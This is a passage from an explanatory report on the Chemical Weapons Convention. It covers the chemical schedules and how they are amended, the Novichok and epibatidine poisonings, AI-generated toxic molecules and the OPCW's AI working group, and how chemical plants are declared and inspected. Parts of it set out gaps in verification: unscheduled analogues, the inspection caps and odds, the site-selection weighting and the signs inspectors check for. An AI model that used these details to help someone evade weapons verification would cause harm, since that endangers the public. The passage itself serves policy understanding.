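Russia denies the accusation. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, said the report relied on a fabricated post from a fake Telegram channel that no longer exists and on documents whose origin nobody can verify, according to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*. If he is right about the video, the case against a particular Russian unit is weaker, but the laboratories still found CS. Tarabrin also accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Ukraine says its forces do not use riot control agents against Russian troops.

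Dutch and German officials have accused Russia of using chloropicrin too, and the Czech Republic (2026) repeated their concern at the Executive Council. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, so it cannot qualify as a riot control agent however it affects people. The laboratory results that Ukraine cites are for riot control agents only. In these exchanges, Russia and Ukraine disagree about who used tear gas, and neither claims that the Convention allows its use in trenches.

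### Research for protection

The Convention's permission for protective purposes also covers defence research. Without that permission, soldiers would have to rely on masks that nobody had tested against the real poison. A defence laboratory uses small amounts of nerve agent to measure how long a filter or suit gives protection, and to check that detectors respond and antidotes work. Chemists also need reference samples to identify an agent in blood or soil after a suspected attack. Safer substitutes can be used in some of these tests, but someone first has to show that the substitute behaves like the agent.

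The Convention limits each State Party to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the main nerve agents, for all permitted purposes together. Even below that limit, a laboratory must be able to justify the amount it holds. The limit makes it hard to supply an army with chemical weapons, because most of the poison in a shell or bomb never reaches anyone. It offers much less protection against an assassination, because one gram of nerve agent is a hundred lethal doses at ten milligrams each.

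Outsiders find it hard to tell protective research from preparation for an attack because much of the work is the same. A team that measures which droplets get through a mask also learns how to defeat that mask, and one that makes a newly reported agent to develop an antidote also learns how to make the agent. The type of chemical is good evidence of purpose elsewhere, but it helps little here because a defence laboratory has an obvious reason to hold VX, which would be suspicious in a paint factory.

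Inspectors can still look for excessive quantities or equipment for filling munitions. But a government with an honest programme also has reason to keep secrets, since publishing the weaknesses of its masks would help an enemy. The Convention requires States Parties to tell the Technical Secretariat about their national protective programmes, which lets other governments compare that information with what they see. In UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (2002), Kelle reported that only a minority had provided it five years after the treaty entered into force.

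### Drafting exceptions

The drafters defined riot control agents by their effects on the body but left "law enforcement" undefined. If they had limited police to riot control agents, the Moscow aerosol would have been plainly unlawful. Leaving the phrase undefined may have helped states agree in 1992, but it made the later dispute much harder to resolve. By 2021, any one state could block an amendment, so the majority adopted an interpretation that its opponents refuse to recognise.

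An exception also needs its own reporting rule. The duty to declare riot control agents should have covered every toxic chemical held for law enforcement, because those left undeclared are the most likely to be used to hide a weapons programme. The drafters added a reporting duty and a limit on quantity for protective research. The limit is useful even when outsiders cannot judge intent, but the reporting duty does little if governments ignore it.

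When a permitted motive is easy to claim, drafters can use a rule that does not depend on motive. Chayes, Meselson and Smith proposed one that would treat every use of tear gas against enemy combatants as a method of warfare. Such a rule will sometimes forbid a use that would have saved lives, but investigators have to establish only who used the gas and against whom, and even that has been difficult in Ukraine.

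## The lists of chemicals and what falls outside them

A list of chemicals is another rule that an official can apply without asking what a chemical's owner wants it for. The Convention's three schedules are such lists, but they govern only reporting and inspection. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the part of the treaty that contains them, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

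### What belongs on each schedule

The drafters sorted chemicals by the risk they pose and by how much industry needs them. To decide whether a chemical belongs in Schedule 1, States Parties consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. They also consider whether it poses a high risk for some other reason, such as a structure similar to a listed agent's, and whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

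Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Some are poisonous enough to be used as weapons, and others are important precursors. Schedule 3 has similar criteria, except that industry may produce its chemicals on a large scale.

The schedules now have 47 entries. The table gives two examples from each schedule. The civilian uses it lists for Schedules 2 and 3 come from the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats.

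| Schedule | Entries | Example | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | HN2, a nitrogen mustard | Cancer treatment |
| 1 | | Saxitoxin, a poison from algae | Diagnostic tests |
| 2 | 14 | Thiodiglycol | Water-based inks, dyes and plastics |
| 2 | | Dimethyl methylphosphonate | Flame retardants |
| 3 | 17 | Phosgene | Foams, coatings, plastics and pharmaceuticals |
| 3 | | Triethanolamine | Personal care, home maintenance and car products |

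Even the chemicals on Schedule 1 have a few medical uses. Singapore Customs (2025) mentions cancer drugs among the products that may involve scheduled chemicals. However, the OPCW's guide lists the civilian use of the four Schedule 1 precursors as "nothing".

The schedule numbers do not rank chemicals by toxicity. Hydrogen cyanide can kill within minutes, but it is on Schedule 3 because industry uses so much of it. Amiton, on Schedule 2, is a nerve agent that chemists first developed as a pesticide.

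### Entries that cover whole families

Some entries name a single chemical and others describe a family. The first entry on Schedule 1, which includes sarin and soman, describes a molecular core and the groups of atoms that can be attached to it. One position can hold any of four small groups, and another can hold a chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms. Every combination counts as listed, so one line of text covers thousands of molecules. Every entry on Schedule 3 names a single chemical.

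Listing chemicals by family partly answers the objection that a list goes out of date, because a chemist cannot avoid an entry by making a small change that the entry already covers. But it also makes the list harder to use, because many officials identify chemicals by registry number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to individual substances. An officer who searches only for the numbers printed in the schedules will miss most members of a family. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has therefore advised against relying on these numbers alone.

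A molecule that departs from a family's described core is unlisted, even if it is as poisonous as the family's members.

### The extra limits on Schedule 1

A State Party may produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the treaty text reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Article II's general list of permitted purposes is broader and includes farming, ordinary industry and law enforcement.

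A state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire at most one tonne in total in any year. A state that made a tonne early in the year and used it all by June could not make more until January.

Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility that the government has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the total for all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. Its production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. The treaty allows limited production elsewhere, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared.

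A State Party may transfer the chemical only to another State Party, which may not pass it on to a third state. Both governments must notify the Technical Secretariat at least 30 days in advance. States Parties later relaxed this rule for saxitoxin. For shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes, the two governments can give notice as late as the time of transfer, so a hospital or laboratory doesn't have to wait a month for a test sample.

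### Why an unlisted chemical is not automatically allowed

Under the general-purpose criterion, an unlisted chemical can be prohibited and a listed one can be lawful. People often miss this because they mistake the schedules for the ban itself.

The treaty's criteria for listing chemicals imply that unlisted chemicals can also be weapons. One reason to add a chemical to Schedule 1 is that someone has already developed or used it "as a chemical weapon as defined in Article II". An unlisted chemical can meet that condition only if the definition already applies to it.

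Listing has some legal effects beyond reporting. The OPCW notes that States Parties may not trade chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2 with countries outside the Convention. If states moved a pesticide to Schedule 1, farmers could no longer spray it, because the schedule's four permitted purposes do not include farming. This is one reason to keep chemicals with substantial civilian uses off that schedule.

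### How states change the lists

The schedules are easier to change than the rest of the treaty, because Article XV has a simpler procedure for them that no single state can block:

1. A State Party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who forwards it to all the parties and then gives them an evaluation.
2. The Executive Council examines the proposal and recommends that the parties adopt or reject it.
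3. The recommendation stands if no State Party objects within 90 days.
4. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides, and a two-thirds majority is enough.
5. The change takes effect for every State Party 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of it.

A state that objects to a change in the lists can delay it but cannot veto it. Governments do not have to ratify such changes, as the Director-General told the Conference (OPCW, 2019), so a state that voted against a new entry would still have to apply it.

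### Novichok

The States Parties first used this procedure to change the schedules after an attack with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, disclosed it in 1992 as negotiators were finishing the Convention, but the schedules they adopted did not include the agents.

On 4 March 2018, someone in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied involvement, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*.

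OPCW teams visited Britain and confirmed the identity of the poison. The Conference described it as "unscheduled" in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The general-purpose criterion already made the poison a chemical weapon, so its absence from the schedules did not give the attackers a legal defence.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The Executive Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019, but a State Party objected within the 90 days allowed, so the proposal went to the Conference.

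Russia had meanwhile submitted its own proposal in November 2018, which also met an objection after the Council examined it. Russia consulted the three other sponsors over the summer of 2019 and submitted a modified text in September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Conference adopted both proposals without a vote on 27 November. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said it was the first update to the Annex on Chemicals in the Convention's history.

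Some of the nerve agents Russia named belong to the families in the other proposal, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists them as examples of those families. Russia's proposal also added one nerve agent that neither family covers and a group of toxic carbamates, a different class of chemical. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

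From that date, the one-tonne limits and the transfer rules applied to the new entries. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained what governments now had to report.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the listing took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW confirmed that he had been exposed to a nerve agent that was similar in structure to some of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. He was the next known victim of a Novichok-type agent after the attack that had led states to change the list. Russia denied responsibility for both attacks.

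### Epibatidine

Navalny survived, returned to Russia and died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Russian officials said he died of natural causes. In October 2026, Britain told the Executive Council that Russia had "highly likely" poisoned him with epibatidine (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

Epibatidine is a toxin that scientists first isolated from the skin of a South American frog. Researchers studied it as a possible painkiller, but the dose that relieves pain is too close to the dose that kills. It does not appear in any of the three schedules of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The only toxins in Schedule 1 are saxitoxin and ricin.

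The general-purpose criterion still covers the poison. A laboratory may hold a small amount for research on pain, but if Britain is right about the cause of death, the poison used was a chemical weapon.

The evidence Britain presented in October is harder to assess. Britain blamed Russia outright for the poisonings of 2018 and 2020 but used the more cautious "highly likely" for 2024, and its statement included no laboratory results. A longer list of chemicals would not settle the dispute over how Navalny died and who was responsible.

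Listing epibatidine would probably not have prevented the alleged poisoning either. A killer needs far less of it than the 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical that a research laboratory can make each year without declaring it. Better laboratory work could help more, because investigators have to recognise an unusual poison before they can trace it. Britain supports a draft decision by the Technical Secretariat to establish a network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins, and expects the network to help with identification and attribution.

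### Computer-designed molecules

Novichoks came from a state weapons programme and epibatidine from a frog, but software can now propose toxic molecules that nobody has made or found in nature. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported using a commercial drug-discovery model to search for harmful molecules. It proposed tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were related to known chemical warfare agents, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of outside experts.

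The researchers made none of these molecules. Toxicity predictions can be wrong, and some molecules that look plausible on a screen are unstable or impractical to make. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to synthesise the chemical, survive the work, test whether it had the predicted effect, produce enough of it and find a way to deliver it. The experiment showed that software can generate many candidates with little effort, but not how many of them could become weapons.

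Some of the later stages may also be getting easier. The OPCW's experts note that the illicit production of warfare agents has long depended on access to ingredients and equipment, and on practical skill that chemists acquire through years of troubleshooting. AI tools can now help with parts of the planning. Some commercial laboratories also let customers submit experiments over the internet for robots to carry out.

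Investigators who look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may get only "a partial picture", because a customer of a remote laboratory might never buy a flask or handle a precursor. The laboratory still has to obtain the materials, so its staff and records could become an important source of evidence.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The Director-General announced the group in July 2024, and it worked throughout 2025 as a temporary part of the Scientific Advisory Board. Its 15 members came from 14 States Parties and included academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. They had to identify how AI might help or undermine the Convention, in areas from planning chemical syntheses to training inspectors.

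Their report, published in March 2026, makes 16 recommendations. Many concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as software to process governments' declarations under human supervision. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Peter Hotchkiss, the Board's secretary, and Hajar Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe its analysis as purely scientific and technical, and say political considerations are for the Director-General and the States Parties.

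The group finds that thousands of chemicals similar to known warfare agents may be comparably lethal but fall outside current controls. It also warns of "blind spots" where someone could make a known agent from unscheduled precursors. It recommends that the Secretariat use AI to look for these gaps itself, so that inspectors and laboratories can prepare before an attack. The results would need strong protection because they would also be useful to an attacker.

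AI could also help identify unknown chemicals. Laboratories usually identify a substance by comparing its spectrum, a measured pattern that helps distinguish one chemical from another, with a library of known spectra. A new poison may have no match in the library. Models that predict spectra from molecular structures could add entries for chemicals nobody has analysed, although laboratories would still have to check the predictions.

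The group also recommends a list of warning signs for national authorities. One possible sign is someone acquiring or making toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, "without legitimate context". Others include unusual queries to synthesis-planning software, sensitive queries made over anonymous connections, and rapid work on new precursors. The group wants experts from States Parties to develop the list in workshops and revise it as the technology changes.

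Officials who used such a list would still have to judge purpose, because a drug company exploring a new class of molecules may also send unusual queries and change its designs quickly. An authority could use the warning signs to decide whom to ask for an explanation, but not to prove that someone was making a weapon. The signs also cover accidental misuse, where a user with too little expertise creates a hazard.

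The recommendation for companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical syntheses is more modest. The Secretariat should keep an up-to-date list of these companies, with special attention to tools the public can use without verification, and make the companies aware of the risks. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it would have to rely on persuasion unless governments passed laws of their own.

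The group also describes measures that vendors could take, but does not include them in its numbered recommendations. A vendor could verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and stated purpose before opening its more advanced functions. It could also screen requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The group drew these ideas partly from work on biological AI tools, where researchers have raised similar concerns.

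A customer can lie about purpose, but the vendor can record the answer and compare it with later requests. Someone who claims to design flame retardants should have little reason to ask repeatedly about nerve agents. These checks work only where a company controls access, so they do not cover open-source tools that people run on their own computers.

If vendors built screening software from the schedules alone, it would block sarin but let through an equally poisonous molecule that isn't listed. The group's wording includes "especially hazardous" chemicals as well as prohibited ones, which would allow a broader filter. The filter's designers would have to decide how much legitimate research they were willing to obstruct.

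### What a new poison changes

Companies and customs offices have no specific duty to report a newly designed nerve agent until it is added to a schedule, and governments may not know it exists. The convention still prohibits the agent, but monitoring based on the schedules is less effective for it.

Amending the lists faster would help only after someone had identified the poison, and in the Novichok case that happened because of an attack. A new entry also has to describe the chemical well enough for companies and customs officers to recognise it, and people looking for a weapon can read that description too. States may therefore sometimes have good reason to keep a dangerous molecule off a public list. They would then have to watch for it through intelligence, laboratory findings and unusual orders, with less help from routine declarations.

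## How industry is declared and inspected

Article VI of the Convention requires each government to report its larger chemical plants to the OPCW and admit inspectors to them. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 of these inspections by August 2025. Most inspections now take place at sites that governments declare for making chemicals that are not on any of the Convention's three schedules.

Suppose a plant in England made 450 tonnes of a pesticide ingredient last year. The ingredient contains phosphorus and is not listed in the Convention's schedules. The plant matters to the OPCW because the equipment and skills used to make one organic phosphorus compound may also work for another, and sarin is an organic phosphorus compound.

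### Which plants a government must declare

The Convention classes this site as an other chemical production facility (OCPF), a category for sites that synthesise unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals". These include nearly all carbon compounds except carbon's oxides and sulphides and metal carbonates. The *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, part of the treaty's verification annex, requires a government to list every site that made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in the previous calendar year. The threshold is lower, at 30 tonnes, for a plant's output of any one such chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because these elements occur in many nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

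The pesticide plant made 450 tonnes. That is above 30 tonnes, so the British government must declare the plant, and above 200 tonnes, so the OPCW may send inspectors. If the site had made 150 tonnes and nothing else, the government would still have had to declare it, but inspectors could not have made a routine visit.

The limits are tighter for scheduled chemicals. The table compares the OCPF rules with those for Schedule 1 and those in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. All quantities are per year.

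| Category | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount at the single small-scale facility; more than 100 g at a research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of another Part A chemical or 1 tonne of a Part B chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively | 48 hours | 96 hours |
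| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | More than 200 tonnes in total | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF | More than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one that contains those elements | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Part A of Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals, including BZ, an incapacitating agent to which the drafters gave the lowest limit. Part B contains precursors such as thiodiglycol. For Schedule 1, the notice period ends when the inspectors reach the country, while for the other categories it ends when they reach the site. Inspectors and the host government can agree to extend a visit beyond the maximum length.

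The categories also differ in which activities must be declared. A government must declare a plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical, or did so in any of the past three years. For Schedule 3, only production counts, so a government must declare a factory that makes phosgene in bulk but not one that buys the same amount to make plastic.

The 200-tonne total for Schedule 3 includes only chemicals that a site makes in amounts above 30 tonnes. A site that makes 120 tonnes of phosgene and 100 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide is therefore open to inspection. A site that makes 190 tonnes of phosgene and 25 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide is not, even though it makes 215 tonnes altogether, because the hydrogen cyanide doesn't count towards the total.

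### From the company to The Hague

Early in the year, the pesticide company adds up its production for the previous calendar year and enters the total in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority (UKNA), an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. UKNA collects information from about 350 organisations a year under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). UKNA combines the returns into a national declaration and sends it to the Technical Secretariat through the OPCW's secure system.

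An OCPF declaration contains little detail. It gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a range for the output. The Secretariat would learn from the pesticide company's entry that one plant made between 200 and 1,000 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, but not the exact figure or the chemical's name.

Declarations for scheduled chemicals must be more detailed. For each Schedule 2 chemical above the threshold, the government reports the actual quantities, the plant's production capacity and whether the plant makes anything else. It must also report the purpose, for instance whether the company turned the chemical into another product on site, sold it at home or exported it, and to which countries. A Schedule 3 declaration also states the purpose, but gives output only as a range. These entries put the general-purpose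 criterion into practice by recording what a company says it is doing with a chemical, which inspectors can then check.

Governments must declare past activity within 90 days after the year ends. They must also declare planned work with Schedule 1 chemicals 90 days before the year begins, and planned work at Schedule 2 and 3 sites 60 days before. If a Schedule 2 or 3 company later adds to its plans, the government must report the addition at least five days before the work starts.

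States have no equivalent duty to declare plans for OCPFs. If the pesticide company opened a second site in January 2027, Britain would not have to report it until the end of March 2028. By then the site could have been running for almost 15 months without being eligible for a routine inspection.

In 2025, 66 British organisations declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998. Nine declared Schedule 2 activities, one declared a Schedule 1 facility, and none declared a Schedule 3 site. The government also collected figures from 253 organisations on smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and on trade in them, which it reports as national totals.

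### Late, missing and mismatched figures

Governments often file late. By 31 March 2026, 90 States Parties had reported declarable activities for 2024, and 21 of them had missed the 31 March 2025 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium filed one day late and Kuwait almost a year late. Late filing can affect inspections because the Secretariat picks sites from the declarations, so it cannot pick a new plant until a government declares it.

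Eleven more states reported that they had nothing to declare for 2024. The remaining 92 parties do not appear on the OPCW's list. Many of them probably have little chemical industry, but the OPCW could not easily tell them apart from states that have never surveyed their companies.

Some governments have left whole types of plant out of their declarations. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board reported that states disagreed about sites that make mixtures containing organic chemicals and sites that use biological processes, such as fermentation. The treaty refers to chemicals "produced by synthesis", and some governments did not think that a biological process counted. The Board considered any process designed to form a chemical substance to be synthesis, whatever the technology.

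The working group suggested exempting other plants from declaration, such as those that make methanol, urea or soap, so that inspectors could concentrate on flexible plants that a company could convert to making scheduled chemicals. It also proposed that OPCW staff visit National Authorities and review how they collect their data. A country whose review went well could eventually have fewer inspections of its sites.

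Another problem is that the tonnage thresholds can miss some of the most dangerous products, which are made in small amounts. The working group pointed to the growing number of plants that make highly active drug ingredients, such as powerful opioids for anaesthesia and toxins for treating cancer. Opioids of this kind killed hostages in the Moscow siege when they were released as an aerosol. A plant could make enough of an opioid to supply many hospitals and still fall far below the 200-tonne threshold. If the drug contains no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the lower threshold does not apply either.

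Governments report their imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical by partner country, so one country's figures can be checked against another's. They often do not match. Suppose one government reports exporting 120 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a neighbour that reports importing only 90. Someone may have diverted the other 30 tonnes, but the last shipment may also have left in December and arrived in January, or the importing country may leave small consignments out of its figures. Britain sets no minimum for these figures, so its totals can differ from those of a partner that does, even when both report honestly.

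Officials in both countries have to check individual shipments to tell an innocent mismatch from a diversion. The working group thought public information could help them, but noted that the Secretariat had used it very little.

### The cap on inspections in one country

The treaty limits how many Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections a State Party can receive in a calendar year, however large its chemical industry. The combined limit for the two categories is three plus 5 per cent of all the sites the state has declared in them, or 20, whichever is lower.

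For a state with 200 declared sites, the cap is three plus 5 per cent of the sites, or 13, so inspectors could visit 6.5 per cent of them in one year. For a state with 400 sites, the formula gives 23, so the limit of 20 applies and inspectors could visit 5 per cent. That limit applies from 340 sites, and each site a state declares beyond that number reduces the share that inspectors can visit. In a state with 1,000 sites, they could visit only 2 per cent.

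The cap can also limit inspections in a medium-sized industry. In 2024, 69 British organisations declared unscheduled organic chemicals and one declared a Schedule 3 chemical. If each had one site, the formula gives a cap of 6.5, or six inspections in practice. Britain received six OCPF inspections that year and none at Schedule 3 sites.

The cap excludes inspections at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, so India's National Authority could record 22 industry inspections in 2023 without a breach. Six were at Schedule 2 sites, 15 at OCPFs and one at a Schedule 3 site.

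A separate rule limits any one site to two routine inspections a year under each of the Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF regimes. Neither this rule nor the cap restricts challenge inspections.

### How the OPCW selects OCPFs

The treaty requires the Secretariat to choose OCPFs for inspection at random, with weights that include a fair geographical spread and what the Secretariat knows about each site. It also provides for proposals by States Parties, on a basis they must agree among themselves.

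When OCPF inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat first drew a state, with equal odds for each, and then drew a site within it. This spread inspections across states but ignored how many sites each had. If a state had only one OCPF, that site was 400 times as likely to be drawn as any one site in a state with 400. From 2008, the Secretariat drew sites in a single step that took account of how many sites a state had and how relevant they were.

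Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, described the method that had replaced this one in 2012. Both worked for the OPCW. The Secretariat gave each site a score, called A15, by multiplying five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals.
- M depends on the declared production range.
- G depends on the site's main activities, which governments report as product codes.
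- P depends on whether the site makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.
- A depends on whether inspectors have visited before.

The slides print the N term as "N1 .5", which is most likely a misprint of N to the power 1.5. If so, a site with four plants would score eight times as much as an otherwise identical site with one. A site with many plants offers more places to make something else, which may be why the formula gives the number of plants so much weight.

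The Secretariat then divided each state's uninspected sites into pools A, B and C, and merged these across states into three worldwide pools. Pool A presumably held the sites of most concern, since most selections came from it. Sites that inspectors had already visited went into pool D.

The 2015 budget allowed 169 OCPF inspections. The Secretariat reserved 20 per cent, or 34, for repeat visits to sites in pool D. It divided the other 135 among uninspected sites, with about 115 (85 per cent) going to pool A, 13 (10 per cent) to pool B and 7 (5 per cent) to pool C. Because some inspections go to pools B and C, a company with a low score cannot count on avoiding inspection.

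Before the draw, staff checked the declarations for errors and ran several simulations to see how the inspections would be distributed across pools and regions. They then froze the data, and the Director-General ran the program that made the official selection.

The method was interim, and the weights may have changed since. According to UKNA's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW now uses algorithms that take account of the risk a site seems to pose, judged from its declaration, and of whether inspectors have visited and how recently. These considerations resemble the 2015 factors, but the guide gives no formula or pool shares.

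### How often inspectors come

In 2015, the OPCW had 4,278 OCPFs to choose from and 169 inspections, enough to visit about 4 per cent of them that year. At that rate, if every site were equally likely to be chosen, each would be inspected about once every 25 years.

At those odds, a site that began breaking the rules would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one inspection in the next five years, and about a one-in-three chance over ten. These are averages. A large site that makes phosphorus compounds and has never been inspected would be more likely than average to be selected, and a small one that makes perfume ingredients would be less likely.

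Inspectors visit sites with more dangerous chemicals more often. UKNA tells companies that, in Britain's experience, inspectors visit Schedule 1 sites every two to three years and Schedule 2 sites every three to four. The 2015 budget provided for 241 inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at OCPFs.

The Executive Council also wanted the visits spread widely. Under guidelines from 2011, at least half of the states with inspectable sites should receive an inspection each year, and no such state should go more than about eight years without one. This treats states more equally, but inspectors may visit a low-risk site in one country before a riskier one elsewhere.

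The total stayed at 241 inspections a year until the COVID-19 pandemic. For 2024 and 2025, the OPCW planned only 200 a year, 130 of them at OCPFs. If the number of inspectable OCPFs was still close to the 2015 figure, that would cover about 3 per cent of them a year, or each one about once every 33 years on average.

In November 2025, the Conference of the States Parties approved a budget with 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The Indian delegation had objected to the lower number for 2026, arguing that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget and that the cut went against a 2023 Conference decision. After the vote, the delegation urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 inspections in 2027 (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025).

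Both numbers depend on states paying their contributions. The Conference noted that 32 states were in arrears, and it approved the 2027 funding only provisionally. The Secretariat also plans to pause operational activities from 1 December 2026, which makes it doubtful that inspectors could complete that year's programme.

### What happens during a visit

If the program selects the pesticide plant, the Secretariat notifies UKNA at least 120 hours before the inspectors are due there, and UKNA telephones the company at once. The company then has about five days to gather its records and make sure the right managers will be there.

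Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and compare their equipment with a list of approved items. The officials also read the inspection mandate, signed by the Director-General, which names the site and sets out what the team must verify. They then escort the inspectors to the plant and stay with them throughout.

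The visit begins with a briefing by the company, which may last up to three hours, although an hour is usually enough. The inspectors arrive knowing very little about how the plant works, so managers explain the layout, the products and how they reached the figures in the declaration. The inspectors may then ask for a tour before they agree a plan with the company and UKNA.

Inspectors then carry out the physical inspection, which centres on the plant that makes the phosphorus compound. They typically also ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings. They may watch staff operate equipment but do not operate it themselves. The treaty's managed-access rules let the company cover sensitive equipment or papers, but the company must still show that it complies.

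At an OCPF, inspectors aim in particular to verify that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, that nobody is making them. They are unlikely to find such chemicals openly labelled, so they look for signs that the plant handles something more dangerous than its declared product. A company secretly making nerve agent would need to contain corrosive ingredients and protect its workers from lethal exposure. UKNA's checklist for companies includes corrosion-resistant reactors, vapour filters and detectors, high-security fencing, and the first-aid staff's medicines and training.

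None of these signs is conclusive at a pesticide plant. Ordinary chemical processes can also be corrosive, and a first-aid room might stock atropine because it treats poisoning by phosphorus-based pesticides as well as by nerve agents. Inspectors have to judge whether the equipment suits the product. Filters far stronger than the pesticide requires, for example, would need an explanation.

The team then goes through the records. For an OCPF, it checks that last year's production was in the declared range, using batch records and other company files. At sites with scheduled chemicals, inspectors attempt a mass balance, which means accounting for all the material that entered and left. For a given period:

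opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

An ink factory might start the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, and buy another 60. If it used 50 tonnes in ink, sold 8 and lost 1 as waste, it should have 6 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 2 tonnes in the tanks, 4 tonnes are missing. The cause could be a faulty gauge or an unrecorded sale, but the company has to find it. Inspectors normally check three years of records at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, and only the previous year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. At all these sites, they can also check the current year's records up to the day of the visit.

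Sampling is less common, and inspectors use it mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. If there is suitable laboratory space, the inspectors analyse the samples on site to check for scheduled chemicals that the company did not declare. Britain had one OCPF inspection with sampling in 2024 and another in 2025.

Inspectors have weaker rights at an OCPF than at a Schedule 2 site. At a Schedule 2 site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the company to provide appropriate records and makes sampling a normal step. At an OCPF, inspectors see records only if they and the host government agree that this would help. They also need agreement on how far they may go into other parts of the site, and on sending a sample to an outside laboratory. National law can make up for some of this. UKNA warns that a company in Britain can be prosecuted if it fails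 to keep adequate records or blocks access.

### The inspection report

The inspectors have another 24 hours to write their preliminary findings. The OPCW's template lists what the government declared beside what the team verified, including the owner's name, the number of plants and the production range. The company and UKNA can suggest corrections and ask the team to take out sensitive business information. The team leader and a UKNA official then sign the report, and the final version usually follows within two weeks.

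Small differences are common, particularly at OCPFs. Suppose the pesticide company changed hands last year and the declaration still gives the old owner. The team would record the error, and the company would correct it in its next declaration. More serious mistakes, such as an undeclared Schedule 2 activity or a badly wrong production figure, become an "issue requiring further attention". The government then has to correct and resubmit its declaration.

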